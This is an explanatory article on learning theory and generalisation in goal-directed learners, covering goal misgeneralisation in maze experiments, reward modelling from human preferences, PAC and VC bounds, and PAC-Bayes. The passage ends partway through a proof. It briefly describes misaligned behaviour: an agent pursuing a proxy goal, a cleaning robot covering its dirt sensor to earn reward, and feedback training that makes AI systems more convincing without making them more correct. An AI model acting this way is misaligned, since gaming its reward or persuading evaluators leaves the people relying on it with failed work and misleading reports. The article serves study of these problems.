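# Learning theory and how goal-directed learners generalise

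## What training can tell us about later behaviour

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies what a learner can conclude from limited data. A typical theorem gives a number of training examples that is enough for the learner's rule to do about as well on new cases as on those examples, provided that the learner picks the rule from a given collection and the data arise in a given way. *Generalisation* is how far performance in training carries over to new cases. Researchers first developed the theory for prediction problems such as sorting images. Some now apply it to *goal-directed learners*, which are trained systems whose behaviour one can predict well by assuming that they pursue some objective. For such a system, one wants to know whether it will still be competent in new cases and what it will use its competence for.

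*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated mouse trained to find cheese in small grid mazes. The mouse earned a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which lay in the top-left corner in most training mazes. Going to the corner therefore earned almost the same reward as going to the cheese, the intended objective. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*: an objective that favours nearly the same behaviour as the intended one in training but different behaviour elsewhere. If the cheese is somewhere else, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will still run there skilfully, and will find the cheese only if it happens to lie on the way. This competent pursuit of an unintended goal in situations that differ from training is called *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*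 (2021) reports an earlier maze experiment in which the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, and the trained agent kept heading there after the cheese was moved.

### Three gaps between a training score and what people want

Suppose that one maze in a hundred has its cheese away from the corner, and that the designers train on 100 mazes. The chance that all 100 have their cheese in the corner is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A mouse that always goes to the corner would then succeed in every training maze, but fail in 1 per cent of the mazes the generator produces. The *sampling gap* is the difference between average performance on the training examples and average performance over the whole distribution they came from. More data shrinks this gap. With 1,000 mazes, the chance that all of them have their cheese in the corner drops to about 4 in 100,000.

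Closing the sampling gap may still do little for the mouse's owner. With unlimited mazes, the designers learn that the corner habit fails 1 per cent of the time, but a training method that stops at nearly optimal behaviour can leave the habit in place. In tests by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, standard training did so until about a tenth of the mazes had their cheese elsewhere. If the mouse is then released in a building where the cheese is hardly ever in the corner, the habit will usually fail. This is the *shift gap*, the difference between performance on the training distribution and performance in other situations. A difference between the situations met in training and those met later is a *distribution shift*. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the difficulty in general terms: infinitely many functions fit the training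 data and disagree elsewhere, so something other than the data must select among them. That something is the learner's *inductive bias*, whatever makes it prefer one solution to another that fits equally well.

In both cases so far, the reward was right because it came with the cheese in every maze. Suppose instead that the designers had triggered the reward with a pressure plate in the corner, because a plate is easier to build than a cheese detector. The corner habit would then score perfectly in training and in any later maze, but the mouse would still leave the cheese behind. This failure comes from the *objective gap*, the difference between the objective the designers measure and the one they intend.

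An observer who sees the mouse sitting in an empty corner cannot tell from that alone which gap is the cause, and the gaps need different remedies. More varied mazes help with the shift gap but not with the pressure plate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between goal misgeneralisation and goal misspecification, in which the given goal is an imperfect stand-in for the intended one. In the experiment it gives as an example of misspecification, feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. The objective gap sometimes vanishes. For example, when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, a sound proof checker measures exactly what people want, but few tasks have such a checker.

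### Loss, value and regret

A few definitions make it possible to say which of these gaps the classical theory closes. The learner picks a rule h from a *hypothesis class* H, the set of rules, functions or policies open to it. For a neural network, H contains one function for each setting of the network's weights. A *loss* ℓ(h, x) measures how badly h does on an example x; in the maze, x is a layout, and the loss could be 1 if the mouse misses the cheese and 0 if it finds it. The examples come from a distribution D, and the *expected loss* is the average over all of it:

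L(h) = E[ℓ(h, x)], with x drawn from D.

The learner has no access to L. It has m examples x₁, …, xₘ, and from these it can compute the *training loss*:

L̂(h) = (1/m) · Σᵢ ℓ(h, xᵢ).

The link between the two quantities is the assumption that the examples are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that every example comes from the same D and no draw influences another. Under this assumption the examples work like a fair opinion poll, and L̂(h) approaches L(h) as m grows for any rule fixed in advance. A rule that the learner chose *because* it did well on these examples needs a more careful argument, since the choice favours rules that did well by luck.

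The best-known form of the classical guarantee is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, the learner returns a rule whose expected loss is within ε of the lowest expected loss in H. The number of examples this takes is the *sample complexity*. Both losses use the same ℓ and the same D, so classical theory addresses the sampling gap but not the shift gap or the objective gap. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that a rule can minimise the expected loss exactly and still fail at something that matters, because the loss barely penalises the failure or because D seldom contains the situation in which it occurs. It gives the example of a cow detector that learned from pictures of cows on grass and misses a cow standing on sand. A guarantee across the shift gap requires a further premise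 that ties later situations to earlier ones, and a guarantee across the objective gap requires one that ties the measured objective to the intended one.

For an agent, the rule is a *policy* π, which gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. A *reward function* R attaches a number to each step, here 1 for the step onto the cheese and 0 for any other. The *value* of a policy in a maze θ is the total reward that it can expect to collect there:

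V(π; θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · Rₜ],

where Rₜ is the reward at time t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *Regret* is the shortfall of a policy's value from that of the best available policy π′:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′.

If γ = 0.99 and the quickest route through a maze brings the reward at t = 20, the best value is 0.99²⁰, about 0.82. A mouse that sits in an empty corner has value 0, so its regret is about 0.82. If 1 per cent of training mazes are like this one and the mouse does perfectly in the rest, its average regret in training is about 0.008. With the same policy, its average regret is a hundred times larger in a building that contains only such mazes. For a learner that improves while it acts, researchers usually add up the regret over time and call the sum *cumulative regret*.

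Value fits into the earlier scheme if we treat each maze as an example and the negative of the value as the loss. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that the scheme covers most of what developers do with language models. In pre-training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the text. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, x is a problem and the loss is the negative of the average reward for the model's attempts. Unlike in sorting images, the situations within an attempt depend on what the policy has just done, even if the problems arrive independently from one distribution. AISI lists as an open question how to extend theories of ordinary training to a learner whose data shift as its policy improves.

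### Learning an objective from human preferences

The maze designers could write their reward function in one line. For most tasks nobody can do that, so developers learn one from people. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) set out the general plan of learning a reward function from a user's feedback, then training a policy with reinforcement learning to optimise it. They assumed that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. In the version now familiar from language models, the feedback consists of comparisons.

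The procedure starts from a *reference policy* π₀, the model before anyone optimises it against a reward. Given a prompt x, the model generates two responses, y and y′. A person marks the better one. Repeating this over many prompts yields n judgements.

Turning judgements into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which carries the names of two statisticians who published it in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r(x, y) and that a person prefers y to y′ with probability

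P(y beats y′) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))).

Dividing through by the numerator shows that only the difference between the scores matters:

P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 2 about 88 per cent. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no probability, so comparisons can never reveal that amount. The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a single score describes all the judges and that their choices become more consistent at exactly this rate as the lead grows.

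Next, the developers fit a *reward model* r̂, a function learned from the feedback that scores behaviour in place of the people who gave it. They put r̂ into the Bradley–Terry formula where r stood and choose the r̂ that makes the recorded judgements most probable. In other words, they minimise the training loss

−(1/n) · Σᵢ log P̂(winner i beats loser i),

where P̂ is the probability computed from r̂. Up to this point the problem is an ordinary one for classical theory, with a hypothesis class of possible reward models, one loss and one distribution of prompts and response pairs.

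Then comes the optimisation. The developers train a new policy π, which usually starts as a copy of π₀, to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), with x drawn from the prompts and y from π.

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and the positive number β sets its weight. *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a single prompt it is

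KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), summed over all responses y,

and the penalty averages this over prompts. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and it becomes infinite if π ever gives a response that π₀ could never give. If π₀ chooses between two responses with equal probability and π chooses between them 90 to 10, it comes to 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2, about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two policies gives a different number, about 0.51, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

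The optimisation problem has an exact solution, in which the policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β). With β = 1, a 2-point advantage in score multiplies a response's odds against another by e², about 7.4. With β = 0.1, the factor is e²⁰, close to 500 million. A small β therefore puts nearly all the probability on the responses the reward model scores highest, while a large β keeps the policy close to the initial policy π₀.

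This procedure has all three gaps. There is a sampling gap because the number of judgements is finite, and an objective gap because the judges mark what convinces them, which need not be what is true or useful. The training itself produces the shift gap. The reward model learned from responses that π₀ gave, but the optimisation moves π towards whatever r̂ scores highly, including responses that r̂ scores highly by mistake and that were too rare in the data for anyone to correct. *Coverage* is how well the training data represent the behaviour that a policy will produce, and the KL penalty is meant to keep π from moving too far outside it.

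Leike and colleagues give a simple proof that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour is possible. The function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in the set of acceptable histories. The proof does not show how to learn this function from feedback.

### Who wants learning theory for this purpose

The proposals have rather different aims. AISI runs the Alignment Project, an international funding programme whose agenda includes using learning theory to find early indicators of failure, impossibility proofs, and better training algorithms. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists learning theory among the fields of its first 60 grants and puts total funding at £27 million, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* dates those grants to 20 February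 2026. Vanessa Kosoy has the most ambitious goal, a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. With such a theory, one could prove that a design is aligned in a model of the world and would then have to trust only the model's assumptions, much as with a provably secure protocol in cryptography. Joar Skalse concentrates on the objective gap. He wants to know which methods of learning a reward arrive at a good one, how much data they need, and how much harm follows when their assumptions about human behaviour are somewhat wrong. He grants that this work does not help with systems that come to pursue something other than the reward they trained on. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would replace the single objective with a large collection of specific requirements and test whether success on the ones used in training extends to others from the same source. That would turn part of the objective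 gap into a sampling gap, where the classical tools work, provided that the collection represents what people want. They leave open how to build such a collection.

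## How many examples are enough to learn a rule

Closing the sampling gap requires showing that, whichever rule the learner returns, its good performance on the training examples is unlikely to be luck. The number of examples needed depends on how rich the hypothesis class is and whether it contains a rule that is exactly right.

### What ε and δ govern

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) introduced the definition that researchers now call PAC learning. It requires an algorithm that uses examples to find a program that recognises a concept. For any target concept in a given class and any distribution of examples, the algorithm must, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, return a program whose error is at most 1/h. It must also run in a reasonable time, though one can drop this condition when only the number of examples matters. Valiant noted that two separate numbers would be more precise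 than the single h, and later writers use ε for the error and δ for the probability of failure.

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.01 and 100 teams run the same algorithm, each on a fresh sample. On average, at least 99 teams will get a rule that errs on at most 1 per cent of new cases. The definition doesn't limit how often any remaining team's rule may err. In general, neither number can be zero. A finite sample can miss a rare kind of case, so ε must allow some error. A sample can also, by bad luck, contain the same maze over and over, and δ allows for that.

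The guarantee holds for any distribution. Valiant explains why with an urn that contains a very large number of marbles of S types, in unknown proportions. After 2h(S + ln h) draws, the probability is more than 1 − 1/h that the types still unseen make up less than 1/h of the marbles. For 10 types and h = 100, that is about 2,900 draws. The proportions do not matter, because a type too rare to turn up in the sample will also be rare in later draws from the same urn.

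### Counting the rules

Suppose a program must predict whether the mouse will fail in a maze, given 20 yes/no features of that maze. Each rule is a checklist with some of the features ticked, and it predicts failure if the maze has at least one ticked feature. There are 2²⁰ checklists, a little over a million. Suppose for now that one of them is always right. The problem is then *realisable*, meaning the hypothesis class contains the true rule. The learner returns any checklist that makes no mistakes on the learner's m examples. How likely is this checklist to be bad, meaning that its expected loss is above ε?

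A single bad rule gets a random example right with probability less than 1 − ε. Since the examples are independent, the probability that it gets all m right is at most

(1 − ε)ᵐ ≤ exp(−εm).

The class may contain many bad rules, but no more than |H|, the number of rules in H. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact called the *union bound*. So the probability that any bad rule has a perfect record is at most

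|H| · exp(−εm).

The learner can return a bad rule only if this happens. Requiring the last expression to be at most δ and taking logarithms gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For the checklists with ε = δ = 0.01, this comes to (13.86 + 4.61)/0.01, or about 1,850 examples. The size of the class matters little, since doubling the number of rules adds only 69 examples. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds about 460. Accuracy matters more, because reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the total ten times larger.

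### When no rule is perfect

Two mazes can share all 20 features and still differ in whether the mouse fails. In that case no checklist is always right, and the learner can only aim for a rule nearly as good as the best in the class. Researchers call this the *agnostic* setting. The learner picks the rule with the lowest training loss, which is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). A perfect record no longer identifies a good rule, so the training loss has to be a reliable estimate of the true loss for all the rules at once.

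For one rule fixed in advance, with a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of a misleading average:

P(|L̂(h) − L(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2mε²).

By the union bound, the probability that this happens to any rule in H is at most 2|H| · exp(−2mε²). Requiring that to be at most δ gives

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²).

For the checklists this is about 95,800 examples. With that many, there is at least a 99 per cent probability that every checklist's training loss is within 0.01 of its expected loss. This property is called *uniform convergence*. It gives a bound for the rule that ERM selects, which *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) calls the "wysiwyg" bound, because what you see in training is what you get.

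Uniform convergence justifies ERM in three steps. Let ĥ be the rule with the lowest training loss and h* the rule with the lowest expected loss. Then

L(ĥ) ≤ L̂(ĥ) + ε ≤ L̂(h*) + ε ≤ L(h*) + 2ε.

The first and last steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest training loss. So 95,800 examples bring the learner within 0.02 of the best checklist. Getting within 0.01 by this argument requires replacing ε with ε/2 in the formula, which quadruples the number of examples to about 383,000.

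This is so much more than 1,850 because one mistake is enough to eliminate a rule only in the realisable case. There, a rule that errs 1 per cent of the time makes its first mistake after about 100 examples on average. Without realisability, the learner may have to distinguish a rule that errs 30 per cent of the time from one that errs 31 per cent. In 100 examples we expect 30 mistakes from one and 31 from the other, but each count typically varies by four or five by chance. The chance variation in an observed error rate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m. Even reducing it to one percentage point takes about 2,100 examples for a single rule, and halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number needed.

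### Infinitely many rules

Many useful classes are infinite, and the formulas with |H| give no useful bound for them. One example is the class of rules that predict failure if the shortest path to the cheese is longer than some threshold a, where a can be any real number. If a computer stores a in, say, 64 bits, there are at most 2⁶⁴ thresholds, so the counting argument applies again. The realisable formula then gives about 4,900 examples at ε = δ = 0.01.

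A direct argument gives a much smaller number. Suppose the true threshold is a*, and a stretch on each side of it contains a fraction ε of all mazes. If at least one example falls in each stretch, any threshold that fits the data lies within them and misclassifies at most a fraction ε of mazes. The probability that a given stretch contains no examples is at most exp(−εm), so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough, which is about 530. The number of thresholds does not appear in this formula. The number of examples needed depends instead on how many different ways the thresholds can label the data.

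The VC dimension measures this. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who published the underlying idea in 1971. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if its rules can label the set in every possible way, which for k inputs means 2ᵏ ways. The *VC dimension* d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

A threshold class has VC dimension 1. It shatters any single input, because the threshold can lie on either side of it, but it cannot shatter two, because no threshold labels the smaller input "failure" and the larger one "success". Rules that label inputs "yes" inside an interval and "no" outside it can label two inputs in all four ways. They cannot label the outer two of three inputs "yes" and the middle one "no", so their VC dimension is 2. The checklists have VC dimension 20. They shatter a set of 20 mazes that each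 have exactly one of the features, a different one for each maze, because ticking the features of the mazes that should be labelled "failure" gives any labelling required. Shattering 21 mazes would take 2²¹ rules, more than the class has.

The VC dimension equals the number of adjustable settings in these examples, but not in general. For example, the rules that round 0.5 · sin(θx) up to the nearest whole number have one setting, θ, and an infinite VC dimension.

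*Sauer's lemma* shows what a finite VC dimension achieves. Let τ(m) be the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on m inputs. If the VC dimension is d, then

τ(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of m. For m ≥ d ≥ 1, the sum is at most (em/d)ᵈ, so the number of labellings grows as a power of m and no longer doubles with each new input. On 100 points the intervals can produce 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 labellings, out of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ conceivable ones.

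To prove uniform convergence from the lemma, we introduce a second sample of m examples. If some rule has a misleading training loss, its average losses on the two samples will probably differ noticeably. Even an infinite class behaves in at most τ(2m) ways on these 2m inputs, so the union bound applies with τ(2m) in place of |H|. The chance of a misleading average falls exponentially in m, while τ(2m) grows only as a power of m, so their product is small for a large enough sample.

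These steps are most of the proof of the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning*. For rules that answer yes or no, with a loss of 1 for each mistake, the following conditions are equivalent:

- H has a finite VC dimension.
- Uniform convergence holds for H.
- H is PAC learnable in the realisable setting.
- H is PAC learnable in the agnostic setting.
- Every version of ERM over H is a successful PAC learner, in either setting.

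The theorem also gives the number of examples needed in the agnostic setting. It is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² times a constant, which lies between two fixed values that do not depend on the class. Similar results hold for some problems with numerical predictions, but for some losses learning is possible without uniform convergence. Large neural networks also learn from far fewer examples than these bounds require, which needs a different explanation.

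### The best rate for realisable problems

For realisable problems there was long a discrepancy between what theorists could prove sufficient and what they could prove necessary. As Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, recounts, the classical upper bound for any learner that fits its data perfectly is a constant times

(d · ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

while the lower bound lacks the factor ln(1/ε). The lower bound is the larger of (d − 1)/(32ε) and ((1 − ε)/ε) · ln(1/δ), for small ε and δ. With the checklists and ε = δ = 0.01, the two expressions are about 59 and 456. No method can give the guarantee with fewer than 456 examples, then, and the counting argument showed that 1,850 are enough.

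Hanneke, building on work by Hans Simon, removed the extra factor for every class of finite VC dimension. The optimal number of examples is a constant times (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. Hanneke's algorithm trains many rules on overlapping parts of the data, each fitting its part perfectly, and takes their majority vote. The result need not be in H, which is essential because learners that must return a rule in H cannot in general avoid the logarithmic factor. In the agnostic setting, by contrast, plain ERM achieves the optimal rate in d, ε and δ, according to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026).

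The algorithm has since become much simpler. Larsen (2022), in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner*, proved that bagging, an ordinary method from 1996, is also optimal. Bagging draws random sub-samples of the data, trains a rule on each and takes a vote among the rules. Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Majority-of-Three*, conjectured that three rules are enough, and proved it for the average error. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (June 2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the full conjecture. Their method splits the sample into three equal blocks, trains a rule that fits each block perfectly, and takes the majority vote. The vote is wrong only where at least two of the rules are wrong, so its error is at most the sum of the overlaps between each pair's mistakes. Most of the proof shows that these overlaps are small.

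"Optimal" here describes how the number of examples grows with d, ε and δ. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy's bound has a constant of 10⁷, so it would require about 25 billion examples for the checklists, while the simple counting argument requires 1,850. The constant comes from the proof technique and is a poor guide to how the vote performs in practice.

### No free lunch

If a class has infinite VC dimension, then for every m it shatters some set of 2m inputs. The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows why m examples are then too few. Let A be any learning algorithm for yes/no questions about the elements of a set X, and let m be less than half the number of elements in X. Then there is a distribution D for which some rule has an expected loss of 0, but A, given m independent examples from D, has a probability of at least 1/7 of returning a rule with an expected loss greater than 1/8. *No-free-lunch theorem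 for machine learning* (Hirata, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof of this version.

The proof starts with 2m inputs, all equally likely, and considers every possible way of labelling them. If an input v is missing from the training sample, the labellings form pairs that differ only at v. Both labellings in a pair produce the same training data, so A gives the same answer at v for both and is wrong for one of them. A is therefore wrong about v for half of all labellings. At least half of the 2m inputs are missing from the sample, so the average loss is at least 1/4, and at least one labelling must be as bad as the average.

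An average loss of 1/4 means that the loss exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If we call this probability p, the average loss is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7.

Such results leave open whether some learning algorithms are better than others on the problems that actually occur. The proof picks the worst labelling for a given learner, and a different learner may find that labelling easy. A learner whose class contains only that labelling, f, needs no data at all. Averaging over all labellings is equivalent to choosing each label by a coin toss, so the labels already seen carry no information about the others. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) similarly objects that the related theorems, which average over all possible data sets, assume there is no structure for a learner to exploit.

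Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, go further and argue for one universal bias, a preference for labellings with short descriptions. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, they construct a learner that does well on all problems with such structure. A sceptic can reply that the preference is itself an assumption about the world. The *Treatise* concedes that defending induction by its past success is circular.

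*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) makes a more modest argument, which seems right. It accepts that any procedure working from data alone must have some bias, but points out that many standard methods also take a model as an input and can be justified relative to that model. ERM is one such method, since it finds nearly the best rule in any learnable class it is given. Whoever chose the class must separately judge whether it suits the problem.

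If every training maze has its cheese in the corner, the mouse's two possible goals, the cheese and the corner, are like one of the pairs in the proof. The theorem does not predict which goal a particular training method will favour.

### Three premises that an agent can break

All the positive results for learning from a sample assume that the examples are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as the later cases, and that the loss correctly measures error. A program that sorts stored photographs has no influence on whether these assumptions hold, but an agent does, because its actions affect what it sees next and sometimes how it is scored.

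**Independent draws.** Suppose the checklist learner has 1,850 records, but they come from only 37 mazes, with 50 steps recorded in each. All the records from a maze share its features and its outcome. A checklist that is wrong about 1 per cent of mazes will then match every record with probability 0.99³⁷, about 69 per cent. With 1,850 independent mazes, the probability would be less than 1 in 100 million. An agent's experience consists of such runs, since each situation follows from its last action. Counting a whole maze as one example can restore independence, but it reduces m from 1,850 to 37. Even that fails if the mouse gnaws through a wall and the next run takes place in the same damaged maze. For examples that arrive in an arbitrary order, theorists use the Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure than the VC dimension that is infinite even for thresholds on the real line.

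**One fixed distribution.** Suppose a mouse wanders through mazes at random, and a program learns from its records to recognise dead ends. Remote corridors make up 1 per cent of the records, so a rule with an expected loss of 1 per cent could be wrong in every one of them. If another mouse then uses the rule to get around faster and spends half its time in remote corridors, its error rate can be 50 per cent. The mazes are the same, but using the rule has changed the distribution. If we know that no situation becomes more than 50 times as frequent, we can keep the expected loss within 1 per cent by requiring an expected loss of 0.0002 under the original distribution. For a class of 2²⁰ rules in the realisable case, that raises the number of examples from about 1,850 to about 92,300. If the new behaviour leads to situations that the old behaviour never produced, no number of records is enough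 without some further assumption.

**A correct measure of error.** A cleaning robot might earn its reward when a sensor reports no dirt. If the robot can cover the sensor, a policy of covering it has low training loss and low expected loss. The theorems apply and their conclusion is true, but it is about the sensor's reports, not the dirt. More training data won't correct the policy, because covering the sensor will earn the reward there too.

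Once the policy is fixed, an independent inspection of about 1,060 randomly chosen rooms is enough to estimate its true failure rate to within 5 percentage points with 99 per cent confidence. This number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which applies without the union bound because there is only one rule to evaluate. The estimate is reliable only if the inspectors judge cleanliness correctly and the robot behaves in the inspected rooms as it does in the others.

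## Why large neural networks generalise

The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so the classical bounds give no useful guarantee for a network with more weights than training examples. Yet such networks often do well on new cases. One possible explanation was that training reaches only a small part of the class of functions the network can represent, and that the classical bounds would still apply to that part. An experiment from 2016 made this explanation hard to defend.

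### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and ships. They then trained the same networks on the same 50,000 photographs with randomly assigned labels. A small version of Inception, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100 per cent training accuracy both times. It classified 85.75 per cent of new photographs correctly after training on the true labels and 9.78 per cent after training on the random ones, which is no better than guessing. Both runs used the same optimiser settings, and the random labels took only somewhat longer to fit. On ImageNet, with over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network reproduced 95.20 per cent of the random labels.

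These CIFAR-10 runs used no explicit *regularisation*, which is any measure added to discourage complicated solutions. Adding random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights raised test accuracy from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, so the network reached most of that accuracy without regularisation.

A bound that depends only on the hypothesis class and the number of examples is the same for both runs. With random labels, the gap between training error and test error was about 90 percentage points, so any valid bound of this kind must be at least that large. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the measured gap was only 14 points. Restricting the class to rules that training can reach doesn't help. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, training reached a near-perfect fit to the random labels, so even this smaller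 class contains rules that memorise noise.

*Rademacher complexity* has the same problem. It measures how well a class can fit random labels on the particular inputs in the sample. For rules that output +1 or −1, it is

R̂(H) = E[max (1/m) · Σᵢ σᵢ · h(xᵢ)], with the maximum over all h in H,

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The result is 0 for a single rule and 1 for a class that shatters the sample. For the million checklists and 1,850 mazes considered earlier, it is at most about 0.12. The usual bound on the expected error is the training error plus R̂(H) and a small term for bad luck. If a class of networks can fit any random labels, R̂(H) is close to 1 and the bound permits an error of 100 per cent.

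Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2m + d weights can produce any labelling of m inputs of d numbers each. For the CIFAR-10 training set, that is about 103,000 weights, a sixteenth as many as their Inception network had.

### An argument against uniform convergence

Theorists responded with bounds that depend on properties of the trained network, such as how far its weights have moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested some of these bounds on networks that classify handwritten digits. In their main setting, ten times as much training data reduced the test error by a factor of about 2.7 but made the bounds nearly five times larger. The problem was less severe when training processed more examples at each step.

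Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that uniform convergence can fail even for a linear classifier. Each input in their example has a few coordinates that reveal its label y, which is +1 or −1, and D coordinates of random noise, with D much larger than m. Training multiplies each example by its label and adds up the results to get the weights. The classifier is right when y times its score for an input is positive. With their choice of constants, the informative coordinates contribute +4 to this product for every input. The noise coordinates contribute about +32 for a training example, because the weights contain that example's own noise. For a new example, their contribution is random and usually small. If D is 1,000 times m, its typical size is about 1, so the classifier errs on roughly 4 new examples in 100,000.

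If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training example, the product becomes 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of them wrong. The reversed sample is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence lets us set aside a small fraction δ of possible samples, but they must be the same ones for every rule. On all the others, every rule that the algorithm might return must have a training loss close to its expected loss. For δ up to 1/4, we cannot set aside enough samples to exclude every case like this one. Some excellent rule therefore has a training error of 100 per cent on one of the remaining samples, and the best possible bound is close to 1. This holds even if the class contains only rules that the algorithm actually returns and whose test error is tiny.

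Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a wide two-layer network that separated points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the trained network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that large networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny fluctuations around the training points.

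This does not contradict the fundamental theorem. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning under every distribution and still fail to explain one algorithm's success under one distribution. The argument also depends on training without explicit regularisation and on a two-sided bound, which must exclude rules that do much worse on the sample than in general as well as rules that do much better.

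One reply uses the second premise. In the problematic pairs, the rule fails on the sample, so a learner that fits its data perfectly would never return it for that sample. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) therefore considers only rules with zero training error, much as the counting argument for perfect checklists did. In one linear regression problem, this restricted form of uniform convergence explains good performance that the ordinary form provably cannot. A second reply, *In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019), applies uniform convergence to a substitute for the learned rule. In linear regression, the substitute is the rule that the same method would have learned from labels without noise. The paper then bounds separately how much the two rules differ in training loss and in expected loss. Both replies show that uniform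 convergence is still useful in problems simple enough to analyse by hand, but neither gives a numerical bound for a large trained network.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds do give such numbers. The union bound for the checklists gave every rule an equal share, δ/|H|, of the permitted probability of failure. But the shares can be unequal. Before seeing the data, choose a *prior* P, a set of weights on the rules that add up to 1, and give rule h the share δ · P(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule then satisfies

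L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)).

With an equal prior over the checklists, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.030. If the designers expect a single feature to be enough, they can divide half of the prior equally among the 20 checklists with one tick. The allowance for those checklists then falls to 0.020, while for all the others it rises only to 0.031. If the designers' guess is wrong, the bound is still valid but slightly looser.

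Network weights vary continuously, so any single setting normally has prior probability zero and the bound is infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by using a *posterior* Q, a distribution over rules that the learner may choose after seeing the data. To make a prediction, it draws a rule from Q. Unlike in ordinary Bayesian statistics, the prior needn't express true beliefs and the posterior needn't come from Bayes' theorem. For losses between 0 and 1, one standard version holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all posteriors at once:

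E[L(h)] ≤ E[L̂(h)] + √((KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m)), with h drawn from Q.

KL(Q ‖ P) measures how far the data have moved the learner from its prior. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*. If KL(Q ‖ P) is 5,000 nats, m is 100,000 and δ is 0.05, then ln(2√m/δ) is about 9.4 and the gap is

√(5,009.4 / 200,000) ≈ 0.16.

A training error of 5 per cent would guarantee an expected error of at most 21 per cent. Reducing the gap from 16 to 5 percentage points with the same KL divergence would take about a million examples.

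The proof has three steps:

1. For any fixed rule, the average of exp(2m(L(h) − L̂(h))²) over all possible samples is at most 2√m.
2. Because P does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds if we also average over rules drawn from P. A non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the average over P on the actual sample is at most 2√m/δ.
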